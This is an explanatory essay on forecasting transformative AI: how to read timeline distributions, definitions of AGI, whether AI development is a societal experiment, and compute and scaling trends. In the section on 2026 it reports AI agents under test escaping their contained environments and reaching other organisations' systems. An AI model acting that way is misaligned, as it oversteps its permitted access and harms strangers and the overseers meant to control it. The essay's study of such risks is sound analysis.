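# AI as an experiment of unknown outcome, and how forecasters express uncertainty about transformative AI

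## What is being forecast, and how to read a forecast

AI forecasting tries to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, how fast it will progress before and after that point, and how it will affect the societies that use it. The field is young. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, but AI forecasters have no record of comparable events to count, because no society has yet built machines that match its members at most mental work. They therefore state their views as probabilities attached to years. News reports often give only a single date, so the reader has to work out what the forecaster expected to happen, how confidently, and on what assumptions.

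Several kinds of people make these forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions to a standing panel of experts, and anyone may enter a prediction on the websites Metaculus and Manifold. Modellers such as Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson compute dates from trends in computing power, while the research groups Epoch AI and METR measure the trends themselves. Others write scenarios, of which *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is the best known. The heads of AI companies also make forecasts in essays and interviews. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked, points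 out that the firms with the largest investments often make the boldest claims about dates. Their spending and their forecasts therefore reinforce each other and do not count as two separate pieces of evidence.

### Arrival, speed and effects

The question "When will it arrive?" can refer to several dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it, the date when firms build it into widely used products, and the date when it begins to have visible effects on productivity, employment or military power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI (roughly, human-level AI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades later. That lag may be a poor guide to AI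 because software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, although signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory around electric motors.

Transformative AI may also exist before the public knows about it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

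Forecasters who expect human-level AI in the same year can still disagree about whether machines far beyond human ability will follow within months or decades. People in the field call this interval the takeoff. Its length depends largely on how much AI research AI can do, since a system that helps build a better successor could shorten every later step. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed largely agreed on how AI would progress up to agents that develop AI on their own, but disagreed about what would come after.

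Some of that progress has already happened. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported as of November 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Neither figure measures how much faster the research itself goes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems can complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they completed tasks that take experts seconds. It adds that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish, and that success on tests does not always lead to productivity at work.

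A forecast of AI's effects can leave out when AGI will arrive. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk (GlobeNewswire, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026). The experts judged that, on current trajectories, 18 of the 24 were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, which the researchers defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. With reasonable and cost-effective precautions, the number fell to five. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could give the same answers because, as Sarma and colleagues also note, dangerous abilities in hacking or biology may come well before AGI by any definition.

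### What the thresholds mean

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is the most common and least precise name for what forecasters are trying to predict. It usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 in an article on military technology. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book.

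*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI and related concepts and proposes a scale for comparing them. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. Most existing definitions fit the Competent level. The definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", fits the Exceptional level. Two researchers who argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI were using a definition that fits "Emerging", the lowest level for AI, which is roughly that of an unskilled person. So a forecaster who says "AGI" may mean systems that already existed in 2023 or systems that outperform 99% of skilled adults. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a different standard, the versatility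 and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%.

The surveys use the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), but they define it differently. Grace and colleagues use it to mean that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them to do it. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025, a repost of a survey run in 2012 and 2013) used it for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a far lower bar. Specialists also confuse the two definitions. Sarma and colleagues give both in their report, and in one place attach the easier one to a result that Grace and colleagues obtained with the harder one.

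*Transformative AI* is defined by its consequences. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky used the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, as long as it had the ones needed to bring about that transition. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, his colleague Muehlhauser found that most readers pictured something much smaller, like the "4th industrial revolution" discussed in business. To correct them, he charted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history, which changed more after the industrial revolution than with the Black Death or either world war. The charts convey the scale, but *The Transformative Potential of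 Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is still far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives three examples of transformative AI, each a change on the scale of a civilisation: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals conflicted with ours, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

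*Superintelligence* lies further up. Morris and colleagues keep the word for a system that outperforms every human across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

The choice of threshold moves a forecast by decades. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave even odds that AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but full automation of all occupations a 50% chance only by 2116. A further round of the same survey, with answers from December 2024, put the two dates at 2042 and 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio. The gap is surprising because occupations consist of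 tasks, and Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it. The wording of the questions may affect the answers as much as the content does.

### The hikers and the cloud

Ord thinks terms as vague as "AGI" can still be useful for forecasting, and he illustrates this with hikers planning to climb a mountain that rises through the clouds. From the valley, they can plan for being "inside the cloud" and "above the cloud", so they bring rope to tie themselves together where visibility is poor and cameras for the view from the top. As they climb, the haze thickens gradually and nobody can say at which step they entered the cloud, but later they all agree that they have come out above it. In Ord's analogy, AGI is the cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above it. While AGI is decades away, a few years' uncertainty about where it begins matters little compared with the uncertainty about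 when anyone will reach it. Those few years matter a good deal once we may already be entering it.

AI researchers already seem to disagree about whether AGI exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that of 103 AI researchers Cybernews polled in October 2026, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 5.9% thought superintelligence was already here. The sample is small, but uncertainty about the future doesn't easily explain a disagreement about what exists now. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, anticipated this kind of disagreement in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, saying that he and his interviewer would "probably not agree on the month or even the year" of AGI's arrival.

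Forecasters could choose an event they can check, such as the year in which AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people now do fully remotely. That date depends on the hardest 1% of those jobs, some of which employers may keep for people because somebody has to bear legal responsibility. A planner also still has to work out how the date relates to the changes that matter. Ord's threshold is closer to what the planner wants to know, but it cannot settle a bet, and his three examples could easily fall in different decades. Scoring forecasts requires the narrower target and resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding whether the event has happened.

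### Reading a distribution

Suppose a forecaster, writing at the end of 2026, gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2034 and a 90% chance by the end of 2070. Grace and colleagues likewise collect three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, then fit a curve to them. The curve is a *cumulative distribution*, which gives the probability that the event has happened by each year, so it never falls.

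The *median year* is 2034, since the forecaster thinks arrival by then exactly as likely as arrival later or never. The *80% interval* runs from the 10% point to the 90% point, here from 2028 to 2070. It is 42 years wide, and the forecaster still sees one chance in five that the event falls outside it. Three points do not settle what happens in the years between, but here is one smooth way to fill them in:

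| By the end of | Chance that it has arrived | Chance that it arrives in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3% |
| 2028 | 10% | 7% |
| 2029 | 18.5% | 8.5% |
| 2030 | 26.5% | 8% |
| 2031 | 33.5% | 7% |
| 2032 | 39.5% | 6% |
| 2033 | 45% | 5.5% |
| 2034 | 50% | 5% |
| 2070 | 90% | under 1% |

The most likely single year, the *mode*, is 2029, five years before the median. But the forecaster sees less than a 10% chance that the event happens in 2029, and less than a 20% chance that it happens by the end of that year. The headline "expert predicts transformative AI in 2029" would mislead nearly all readers, even though it correctly reports the mode.

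The curve peaks early and then trails off for decades partly because something can arrive for the first time only if it has not arrived already. Suppose the chance of arrival is 8% in every year that begins without it. The probability that it first arrives in year one is then 8%, in year two 0.92 × 8%, or about 7.4%, and in year three about 6.8%. In general, the probability for year *n* is *h*(1 − *h*)^(*n* − 1), where *h* is the yearly chance. The first year is the most likely, though the median falls in the ninth. If the forecaster thinks today's systems need at least a few more years of work, the peak moves a little later, as in the table.

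A constant 8% yearly chance would bring the total to 90% in about 28 years, but the invented forecaster's total takes 44 years to get there. The difference comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the yearly chance. Present methods may be enough given more computing power, in which case the wait is short. But the field may need ideas that nobody has had yet, investors may lose patience, or governments may step in. Each year that passes without arrival makes these slower scenarios more credible, so the estimated yearly chance falls and the right tail of the forecast grows longer. The left side has no matching tail because the event cannot arrive in the past.

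Real forecasts have this shape. Ord, who argues that nearly everyone should hold a wide distribution, describes Kokotajlo's forecast for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median is 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Many published dates also depend on a condition. The 2047 date for HLMI assumes that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so it is a *conditional forecast*, one that applies only if its stated assumption is true. A reader could accept the forecast's 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 under that assumption, but also think there is a 20% chance of a major disruption before then, such as a great war, and only a 10% chance of HLMI by 2047 if it happens. That reader's overall probability of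 HLMI by 2047 is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%, so their median date is later than 2047.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

These percentages have a different basis from casino odds, though they look similar. The economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where the probabilities are known, from *uncertainty*, where they can't be measured. A roulette player faces risk because she knows the exact odds, even though she can't tell where the ball will land. Someone who opens the first café in a remote village faces uncertainty because there is no group of similar cafés in similar villages whose survival rate they could calculate.

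*Deep uncertainty* is worse still, because experts cannot agree on how things work, on the probabilities, or on how good or bad the outcomes would be. A family can face this when two doctors explain a parent's illness differently and give different odds for each treatment, and nobody can settle whether a longer life or a more independent one would be better.

Forecasts of transformative AI resemble the family's case more than the gambler's. Researchers disagree about the model, above all about whether applying more computing power to present methods will be enough. They also disagree about the probabilities. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Researchers disagree about value too. The respondents surveyed by Grace and colleagues were split on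 whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. "50% by 2034" therefore expresses one person's confidence, roughly the odds at which that person would take either side of a bet, rather than a measured frequency. Other people can still compare it with their own odds and score it once the date has passed, which they could not do with "soon".

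## Why AI development is called an experiment

AI companies keep building more capable systems while experts disagree about how those systems will affect the world, and many people call this an experiment. Sometimes they mean only that nobody knows the result. Often they also mean that the companies are experimenting on everyone else and have the obligations that experimenters have to their subjects. Someone can agree that the result is unknown and still reject this accusation. Scientists did not mean the word as an accusation when they first applied it to something happening to the whole planet.

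### Where the description comes from

In the mid-1950s few scientists worried about the carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil, because they assumed the oceans would absorb nearly all of it. The oceanographer Roger Revelle worked out that the chemistry of seawater prevents this. The sea reaches a new balance with the air after absorbing only about a tenth as much extra gas as a simple calculation suggests. Revelle added this finding to the draft of a 1957 paper with the chemist Hans Suess, and wrote in the conclusion that "Human beings are now carrying out a large scale geophysical experiment". He added that the experiment could not have happened in the past and could not be repeated.

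Revelle meant that sentence to describe a research opportunity, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Roger Revelle's Discovery* (2021), though people now quote it as an early warning about climate change. "Experiment" sounded benign and progressive to him, as it did to most scientists, and one historian judged that the paper "was basically a grant proposal". Revelle had begun to mention possible harm in public, but as late as 1966 he wrote that the rise in carbon dioxide called for more curiosity than apprehension. He projected that carbon dioxide would level off after a few centuries at no more than 40% above its starting point, because he assumed that industrial emissions would continue at the same rate.

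Keeling's *Influence of Mauna Loa* attributes a sterner version of the quotation to the 1957 paper: "man is unwittingly conducting a vast geophysical experiment". That sentence comes from a 1965 report by the US president's science advisers, for which Revelle led the work on carbon dioxide. "Unwittingly" changes the meaning a good deal, because a scientist who sets up an experiment knows it is happening.

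Social scientists have applied the word "experiment" to society since at least the 1920s. In 1921 the Chicago sociologist Albion Small remarked that laboratory scientists can arrange their own experiments, while social scientists mostly have theirs arranged for them. The philosopher John Dewey described the formation of states as an experimental process. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) traces the idea from these writers to engineering, where it became part of a moral argument. In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued that engineers experiment on society and should therefore seek the informed consent of the people affected, as doctors do.

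Krohn and Weyer (1994) argued in *Society as a laboratory* that some technologies break a bargain between science and society. Since the seventeenth century, societies have allowed scientists to make mistakes without answering for the consequences, on two conditions. First, laboratory work must have practically no effect outside the laboratory, because researchers can reverse it, interrupt it or keep it small. Second, scientific claims must have practically no effect on everyday debate until other scientists have accepted them. Nuclear power stations, large dams and genetically modified bacteria break the first condition, because nobody can finish testing them without using them. The rest of society then bears the risk of scientific error without having agreed to it.

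The word "experiment" reached a mass audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The "experiments" in the title are training runs, which take place inside a company before any customer sees the result. Martin and Schinzinger, and later van de Poel, had been writing about what happens when a finished technology enters society. People who call AI an experiment rarely specify whether they mean its training or its introduction into society, and some of the arguments apply to only one.

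### The argument, premise by premise

Nobody has much experience of running AI. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when operating experience is too limited to show its social benefits and risks. Google's computerised glasses met this definition, but a new bridge of a familiar design would not. A technology can also be familiar in some respects and experimental in others. Engineers have run nuclear reactors for more than fifty years, but that is very little experience for judging whether waste can be stored safely for up to 10,000 years. Experience of AI is similarly uneven. By late 2026 the public had almost four years' experience of chatbots, much less of agents that carry out long tasks without supervision, and none of machines that outperform people at most mental work. Companies also replace their leading models within months, so people have often moved to a newer model by the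 time they know the old one well.

The important effects may also appear only after release. *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (Van de Poel, 2023) gives three reasons why a technology has effects that nobody intended: its makers were careless, they were careful but lacked knowledge that nobody could have expected them to have, or the outcome depended on choices that other people had yet to make. Testing helps a great deal with carelessness and somewhat with ignorance, but it cannot reveal choices that people have not yet made. No laboratory test in 2022 could have established how schools would respond to essays written by chatbots, because the schools had not decided.

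He thinks AI is especially prone to this last kind of surprise because AI systems act without supervision, respond to their surroundings and adapt to them. Most chatbots do not keep learning from their users as he describes, since the company fixes the model's internal numbers before release and changes them only in updates. But people connect the models to new tools, give them new instructions and set them to work with other models, so the system around a fixed model keeps changing. The same chapter dismisses the fear of AI taking over from humanity as unrealistic for the foreseeable future, arguing that people had more reason to worry about systems not intelligent enough for their tasks. That judgement was about the AI of the early 2020s, and his argument about surprises does not depend on it.

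Testing can miss dangers, as it did in nuclear power. An official American study of reactor safety in 1974 did not consider that burning cable insulation might start a major accident. A year later, Krohn and Weyer recount, someone using a candle to look for leaks at the Browns Ferry plant caused a serious fire. Engineers then ran simulations that assumed candles might be dangerous, and found unexpected faults in almost every American reactor. Krohn and Weyer conclude that a theory about how to prevent accidents can be tested only by the accidents it is meant to prevent.

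By the time the effects of AI are clear, it may be too late to do much about them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out this problem, the dilemma of control, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young enough to control, he observes, too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it, and once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how this happens as people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology and groups form that have an interest in keeping it. A hospital that has rebuilt its records and rotas around an AI system, and let go the staff who did the work before, will resist even a good rule that takes the system away.

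Collingridge proposed ways to handle the dilemma, although people who cite him often mention only the problem. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from error, and making experts less dogmatic. He also distrusted large scale because, as Genus and Stirling explain, many small units of production leave a society with far more options than a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. The most advanced AI comes from a handful of companies with enormous data centres, which is close to the arrangement he warned against. Smaller models that anyone can download leave more options open, but nobody can recall them once they are released.

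There is also only one world, so nobody can compare it with a similar world without AI. Doctors learn what a drug does by comparing patients who took it with similar patients who did not. No such comparison is possible for effects on the whole of humanity, and if one of those effects were extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it. Smaller effects are easier to study. Between 1968 and 1982, American researchers tested income support schemes in trials that were randomised as far as possible, and economists today can compare firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it late. The lack of a second world therefore matters most for the largest effects. A change with no comparison group is more dangerous to make and teaches us less. This strengthens the accusation made by calling AI development an experiment, but it also makes AI development less like what scientists do in a laboratory.

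Finally, the people affected were not asked for their consent. An expert group advising the European Commission wrote in 2007 that citizens were being enrolled "in experiments which are not called by name". Martin and Schinzinger's remedy was informed consent, but van de Poel doubts that it can work for technology. It would be very hard to find everyone a new technology might affect, and if they all had to agree, any one of them could veto something that would greatly benefit the rest. This problem arises because the risks of technology are often collective. A patient can avoid a drug's side effects by refusing it, but someone who refuses to use nuclear electricity faces the same risk of a meltdown as the neighbours. People also can hardly be well informed about risks that nobody knows. Martin and Schinzinger proposed that a representative group might consent on behalf of others in a similar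 position. They left it unclear whether the group would have to be unanimous, which would bring back the veto, or could decide by majority, in which case the minority would not have consented.

The rules that protect people in experiments depend on who runs the experiment. A university scientist usually needs an ethics committee's approval to interview people, while a journalist who asks the same questions does not. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, finds the same inconsistency in research. Universities and publicly funded projects must follow research ethics rules, while a company can test different versions of its service on millions of people who may not know about it. He finds no difference between the two kinds of research that would justify this, and he worries that researchers can avoid the rules by working with partners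 who are exempt. Accepting a company's terms of service is weak consent, and people who are affected without using the service, such as a translator who loses work to a chatbot, have not accepted those terms.

If AI companies are doing something whose effects they cannot foresee, to people who did not agree to it and may be unable to undo it, they owe those people some of the care that medical researchers owe their subjects. These premises don't establish how likely a disaster is, and forecasters' estimates of that likelihood vary widely.

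### Does the word fit?

Peter Kroes, a philosopher of technology at the same university as van de Poel, thinks the analogy fails before any ethical questions arise. In *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, Kroes (2015) argues that an experimenter in the natural or social sciences stands outside the thing she studies. She decides how to set it up and under what conditions to observe it, then leaves it alone to see what it does. She cannot control the result, or the experiment would be pointless, but she can normally decide when to start and stop.

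A system like an electricity network has no such outside, because anyone who introduces a new technology into it becomes a participant in it. The network includes cables, power stations, laws, billing systems, insurers and operators, and it works only if they all fit together. Operators may go on strike, or break a protocol because they think following it is wrong. People within the network have different ideas of what it is for, and redesign parts of it to suit those ideas. The whole may also behave in ways nobody could have predicted from the parts, as some large blackouts seem to show. Kroes concludes that we should be cautious about applying moral rules made for ordinary experiments, such as informed consent, to systems like this.

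His description fits AI rather well, and in one respect AI goes further than his examples. At companies where AI now writes most of the new code, the experimenters use the technology they are testing to do their work. If they use one model to write the software that monitors the next, a fault in the first model could make it harder for them to notice a fault in the second.

One reply is that Kroes has the wrong model of an experiment. *Society as experiment* (Gross and Krohn, 2005) argues for a notion of experiment that does not take the natural science laboratory as its ideal, so that a society could experiment on itself. Kroes himself considers something similar, the "design experiment", in which people improve what they are doing as they go and nobody has full control. He is not convinced, and asks what people have learned, and about which system, if they keep changing the system during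 the experiment. AI companies face this problem whenever they update a model, since what users learned about the old version may not be true of the new one. But engineers have always learned by revising their designs, and what they learn is still useful even if it is less exact than what a physicist learns.

Another reply is that the open letter of 2023 used the word "experiment" accurately, because it asked for a pause in training runs. Kroes's objection is strongest against the claim that the spread of AI through society is an experiment. It is much weaker against the claim that a training run is one, because the company chooses the data, the computers and the training method, measures the result, and can switch the machines off.

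Another complaint is that the word "experiment" covers too much. If unforeseen effects are enough to make something an experiment, then the telephone and the shipping container were experiments too. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* accepts much of this and treats "experimental" as a matter of degree, so that even a new bridge may be experimental to some extent. Krohn and Weyer are stricter. They agree that it would be too broad to call virtually every social change an experiment, and they require hypotheses about what will happen, a situation set up to test them in which somebody observes the effects, and an organised research process. Where there is no organised research, they prefer the term "hazardous evolutionary changes".

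By that standard, a training run is an experiment. The release of a chatbot is partly one, because the company records how people use the product and tests changes to it. AI's effect on employment or democracy mostly doesn't count as one, because the companies did not set out to study it and have no hypothesis that the result could refute. Krohn and Weyer allow for a case in between, where scientists begin to monitor a dangerous development after it has started and so make it more like an experiment. Much of the research on AI's social effects seems to fit this case.

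Calling AI development an experiment can also obscure who is responsible for it. Revelle wrote that "human beings" were carrying out his experiment, which was reasonable when almost everyone in the industrial world burned coal or oil. Far fewer people decide how to train an advanced AI model. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* similarly criticizes writers who describe AI as an independent force acting on Americans. Most scholars of technology think that societies shape their technologies, but public figures who speak about AI, including computer scientists, tend to present it as out of control. The phrase "humanity is running an experiment" has the same fault, because it makes the decisions of a few companies and their investors sound like something that happened to everyone. Writers can avoid this by specifying who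 is experimenting on whom. A medical trial has a named investigator who is accountable for it, so taking the comparison seriously should draw more attention to the companies.

### Experimenting by default and experimenting deliberately

Van de Poel can concede much to Kroes because he considers the introduction of a technology an experiment by default, not yet a proper one. However hard people try to foresee the consequences, some will surprise them, and everyone will learn about those by living through them. People can choose to go on like this or to experiment deliberately, by arranging the introduction so that they notice the surprises, limit the damage and change course in response.

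This approach is older than the debate about AI. The philosopher Karl Popper recommended social reform in small steps that people could learn from, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom thought governments had to "muddle through" because nobody knows enough to plan on a large scale. Van de Poel added sixteen conditions for experimenting responsibly. He went through three codes for research on human beings: the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule. He matched each article to a principle of medical ethics, then asked what the article could mean for a technology with no doctor, no list of patients and largely unknown risks.

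Seven of van de Poel's conditions serve to avoid harm. Two concern benefits and the division of responsibilities, and the second of these responds to Kroes's objection. Since there is no single experimenter, somebody has to settle who will monitor, adapt and stop the experiment. Under the four conditions that replace individual consent, people should be informed, democratically legitimate bodies should approve the experiment, and its subjects should be able to influence it and withdraw. The last three cover the protection of vulnerable people, the fair distribution of risks and compensation for irreversible harm. A weightier moral reason can override any of the conditions, and van de Poel does not intend them as a checklist. They are still a good way to judge how deliberate an experiment is, and six of them bear directly on what AI companies and governments did in 2026.

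### Six conditions and the record of 2026

AI developers have not always monitored their experiments in the sense that van de Poel intends. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under test had reached computer systems belonging to other organisations. In one case the organisation that had been attacked announced the intrusion before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were the likely cause. OpenAI and outside researchers later examined the agents' behaviour and published detailed reports. The developers had kept good enough records to reconstruct what had happened, but they did not notice in time to prevent it.

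*Ability to stop.* He asks that people be able and willing to adapt or end the experiment. OpenAI paused part of its training in August and announced a much wider pause in September, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training and testing for several weeks. These pauses count against the strong form of sceptics' earlier argument that no company would stop while its competitors carried on. But they were short or partial, and the companies chose when to begin them and what would justify ending them. They are also weak evidence of whether anyone could stop a product that millions of people rely on, which Collingridge's dilemma suggests would be much harder. Kroes points out that an experiment can even destroy the means of stopping it, as the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster did.

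Containment is the first half of Krohn and Weyer's bargain, under which laboratory work has practically no effect on the world outside. The agents that reached outside systems did so from environments that were supposed to contain them. If a model can affect strangers while the company is still testing it, those strangers are already subjects of the experiment, and decisions about release come too late to protect them. This weakens the distinction between training a model and releasing it, and a company can no longer argue that whatever happens before release is its own affair. Van de Poel asks only for containment "as far as reasonably possible", so a single failure does not settle whether a company has met the condition. But repeated failures at more than one company suggest that the precautions had fallen behind what the models could do.

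*Gradual scaling.* Van de Poel recommends scaling up slowly, both to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four steps over about nine months in 2019, beginning with the smallest version. In September 2026 OpenAI and Google took a similar approach by giving selected organisations access to their newest models first, but OpenAI planned to open its model to paying customers within days. A few days may be enough to find a hole in the safeguards and limit the damage from obvious faults, but that is far too short to learn how the model affects schoolchildren or the market for junior programmers.

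*Democratic approval.* In September 2026 six technology companies signed an accord with the US president on internal controls and outside auditors. The president's involvement gives the accord some democratic backing, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. New York's RAISE Act comes closer to what van de Poel has in mind, because an elected legislature passed it and it places legal duties on the developers of the most advanced models. It takes effect in January 2027. Neither the accord nor the Act requires a public body to approve a training run or a release in advance, as a regulator approves a clinical trial. An auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises, but has no authority to decide whether the public should bear the risk. The developers might reasonably reply that no legislature approved the internet either. Van de Poel would answer that majority approval stands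 in for the consent that individuals cannot give, and is needed more as the collective risk grows.

In his 2023 chapter, van de Poel asks that the development of an AI system be reversible, for instance by storing earlier versions so that people can go back to one that behaved well. Companies can do this with the models on their own computers. But he accepts that nobody could reverse all the consequences of using AI, and Kroes makes the same point about experiments in general, since a beam loaded until it buckles will not straighten when the test ends. Restoring last month's model does not return stolen data or rebuild a profession that people have stopped training for. For harms like these, van de Poel's framework requires compensation, which is possible only if somebody can trace the harm to a particular company. Tracing it is feasible for data theft but very difficult for a slow change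 in the labour market.

### The case for gradual release

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) makes a serious argument that releasing AI in stages is the responsible way to run the experiment. If a company kept its work secret until the technology was very powerful, society would have to adapt all at once. Staged release lets people learn what the systems are good and bad at while the stakes are relatively low, gives governments time to make rules, and lets the company correct its mistakes before it builds something stronger. On this view, laboratory testing cannot replace release, because millions of people will use the system in ways its makers never imagined.

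Van de Poel holds nearly the same position. He too doubts that anyone can foresee the important effects, and he draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who warned that trying to anticipate and prevent every danger often weakens a society's ability to deal with unexpected ones. Schools, courts and banks that have already coped with mediocre AI should be better prepared for good AI. Anyone who objects to gradual release as such must either explain why a sudden release would be better or argue that companies should not build the systems at all.

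The argument for gradual release relies on trial and error, so each step must be small enough that people can survive a mistake and try again. They also need enough time between steps to learn something and enough freedom to act on it. A company that expects a competitor to release a stronger model next month has little of that freedom. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, addressed this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate the speed at which they advance, and for international cooperation to the same end. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Coordinating speed is harder because no company can do it alone, but gradual release needs it most, because slower progress would leave more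 time between steps.

Gradual release also lets society learn only about the systems that companies release. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to increasingly keep their strongest systems for internal use. If they do, the public will be learning from weaker models than the ones companies use to build their next systems.

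## Why the pace and direction of progress are hard to predict

AI companies buy chips, electricity and data, and use them to train a model. They test the model and sell it to people who try to get work done with it. AI changes wages, schools or wars only when enough of those people succeed. Every step is uncertain, but forecasters have good records of the early steps and poor records of the later ones, which most people care about more.

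The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, consulted experts about how AI might progress by the end of the decade, and they had little confidence in their own predictions. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) could not rule out either a plateau at about the 2025 level or systems that surpass people at most things by 2030.

### Money, chips, power and data

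Since 2010, the computing used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year. That trend is regular enough to extrapolate, but continuing it would require rapidly rising spending. Hobbs and colleagues report that the cost of the computing behind a leading model rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run would have to spend $172 billion on one five years later. Investors will pay only if they expect customers to find the models useful, so predicting growth in computing also requires predicting how useful the models will be.

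Physical supply is easier to estimate. A 2024 analysis cited in the OECD paper found that by 2030 developers could probably train models with 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4. It projected that electricity would become a limit around then, with other shortages at about the same time or later. Nobody has attempted training on that scale, and local politics can delay construction. Objections over water use held up a data centre in Chile, for instance, though newer designs that need no fresh water supply may avoid that dispute.

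Better methods also let developers do more with the computing they already have. Between 2012 and 2023, the amount needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which had the same effect as multiplying the available computing by 2.8 each year. Combined with the growth in computing itself, this gave developers the equivalent of more than eleven times as much computing every year. The improvement in methods will slow if researchers have already found the easiest gains. It may also slow if growth in computing does, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. In that case, a shortage of electricity would slow both.

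### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge body of text (strictly, the next word or piece of a word). Its error on each word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A confident correct guess therefore costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Researchers average this error over text the model has not seen. *Scaling laws* are the regular curves they find when they plot the average against the size of the model, the amount of data or the computing used in training. A simple version is

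*L*(*C*) = *E* + *kC*^(−*a*)

where *L* is the average error and *C* the amount of computing. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited computing, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and researchers choose *k* and *a* to fit past models. Suppose *a* is 0.05. Ten times as much computing then multiplies the removable part of the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so it falls by 11%. The 10,000-fold increase that may be possible by 2030 would cut it by 37%.

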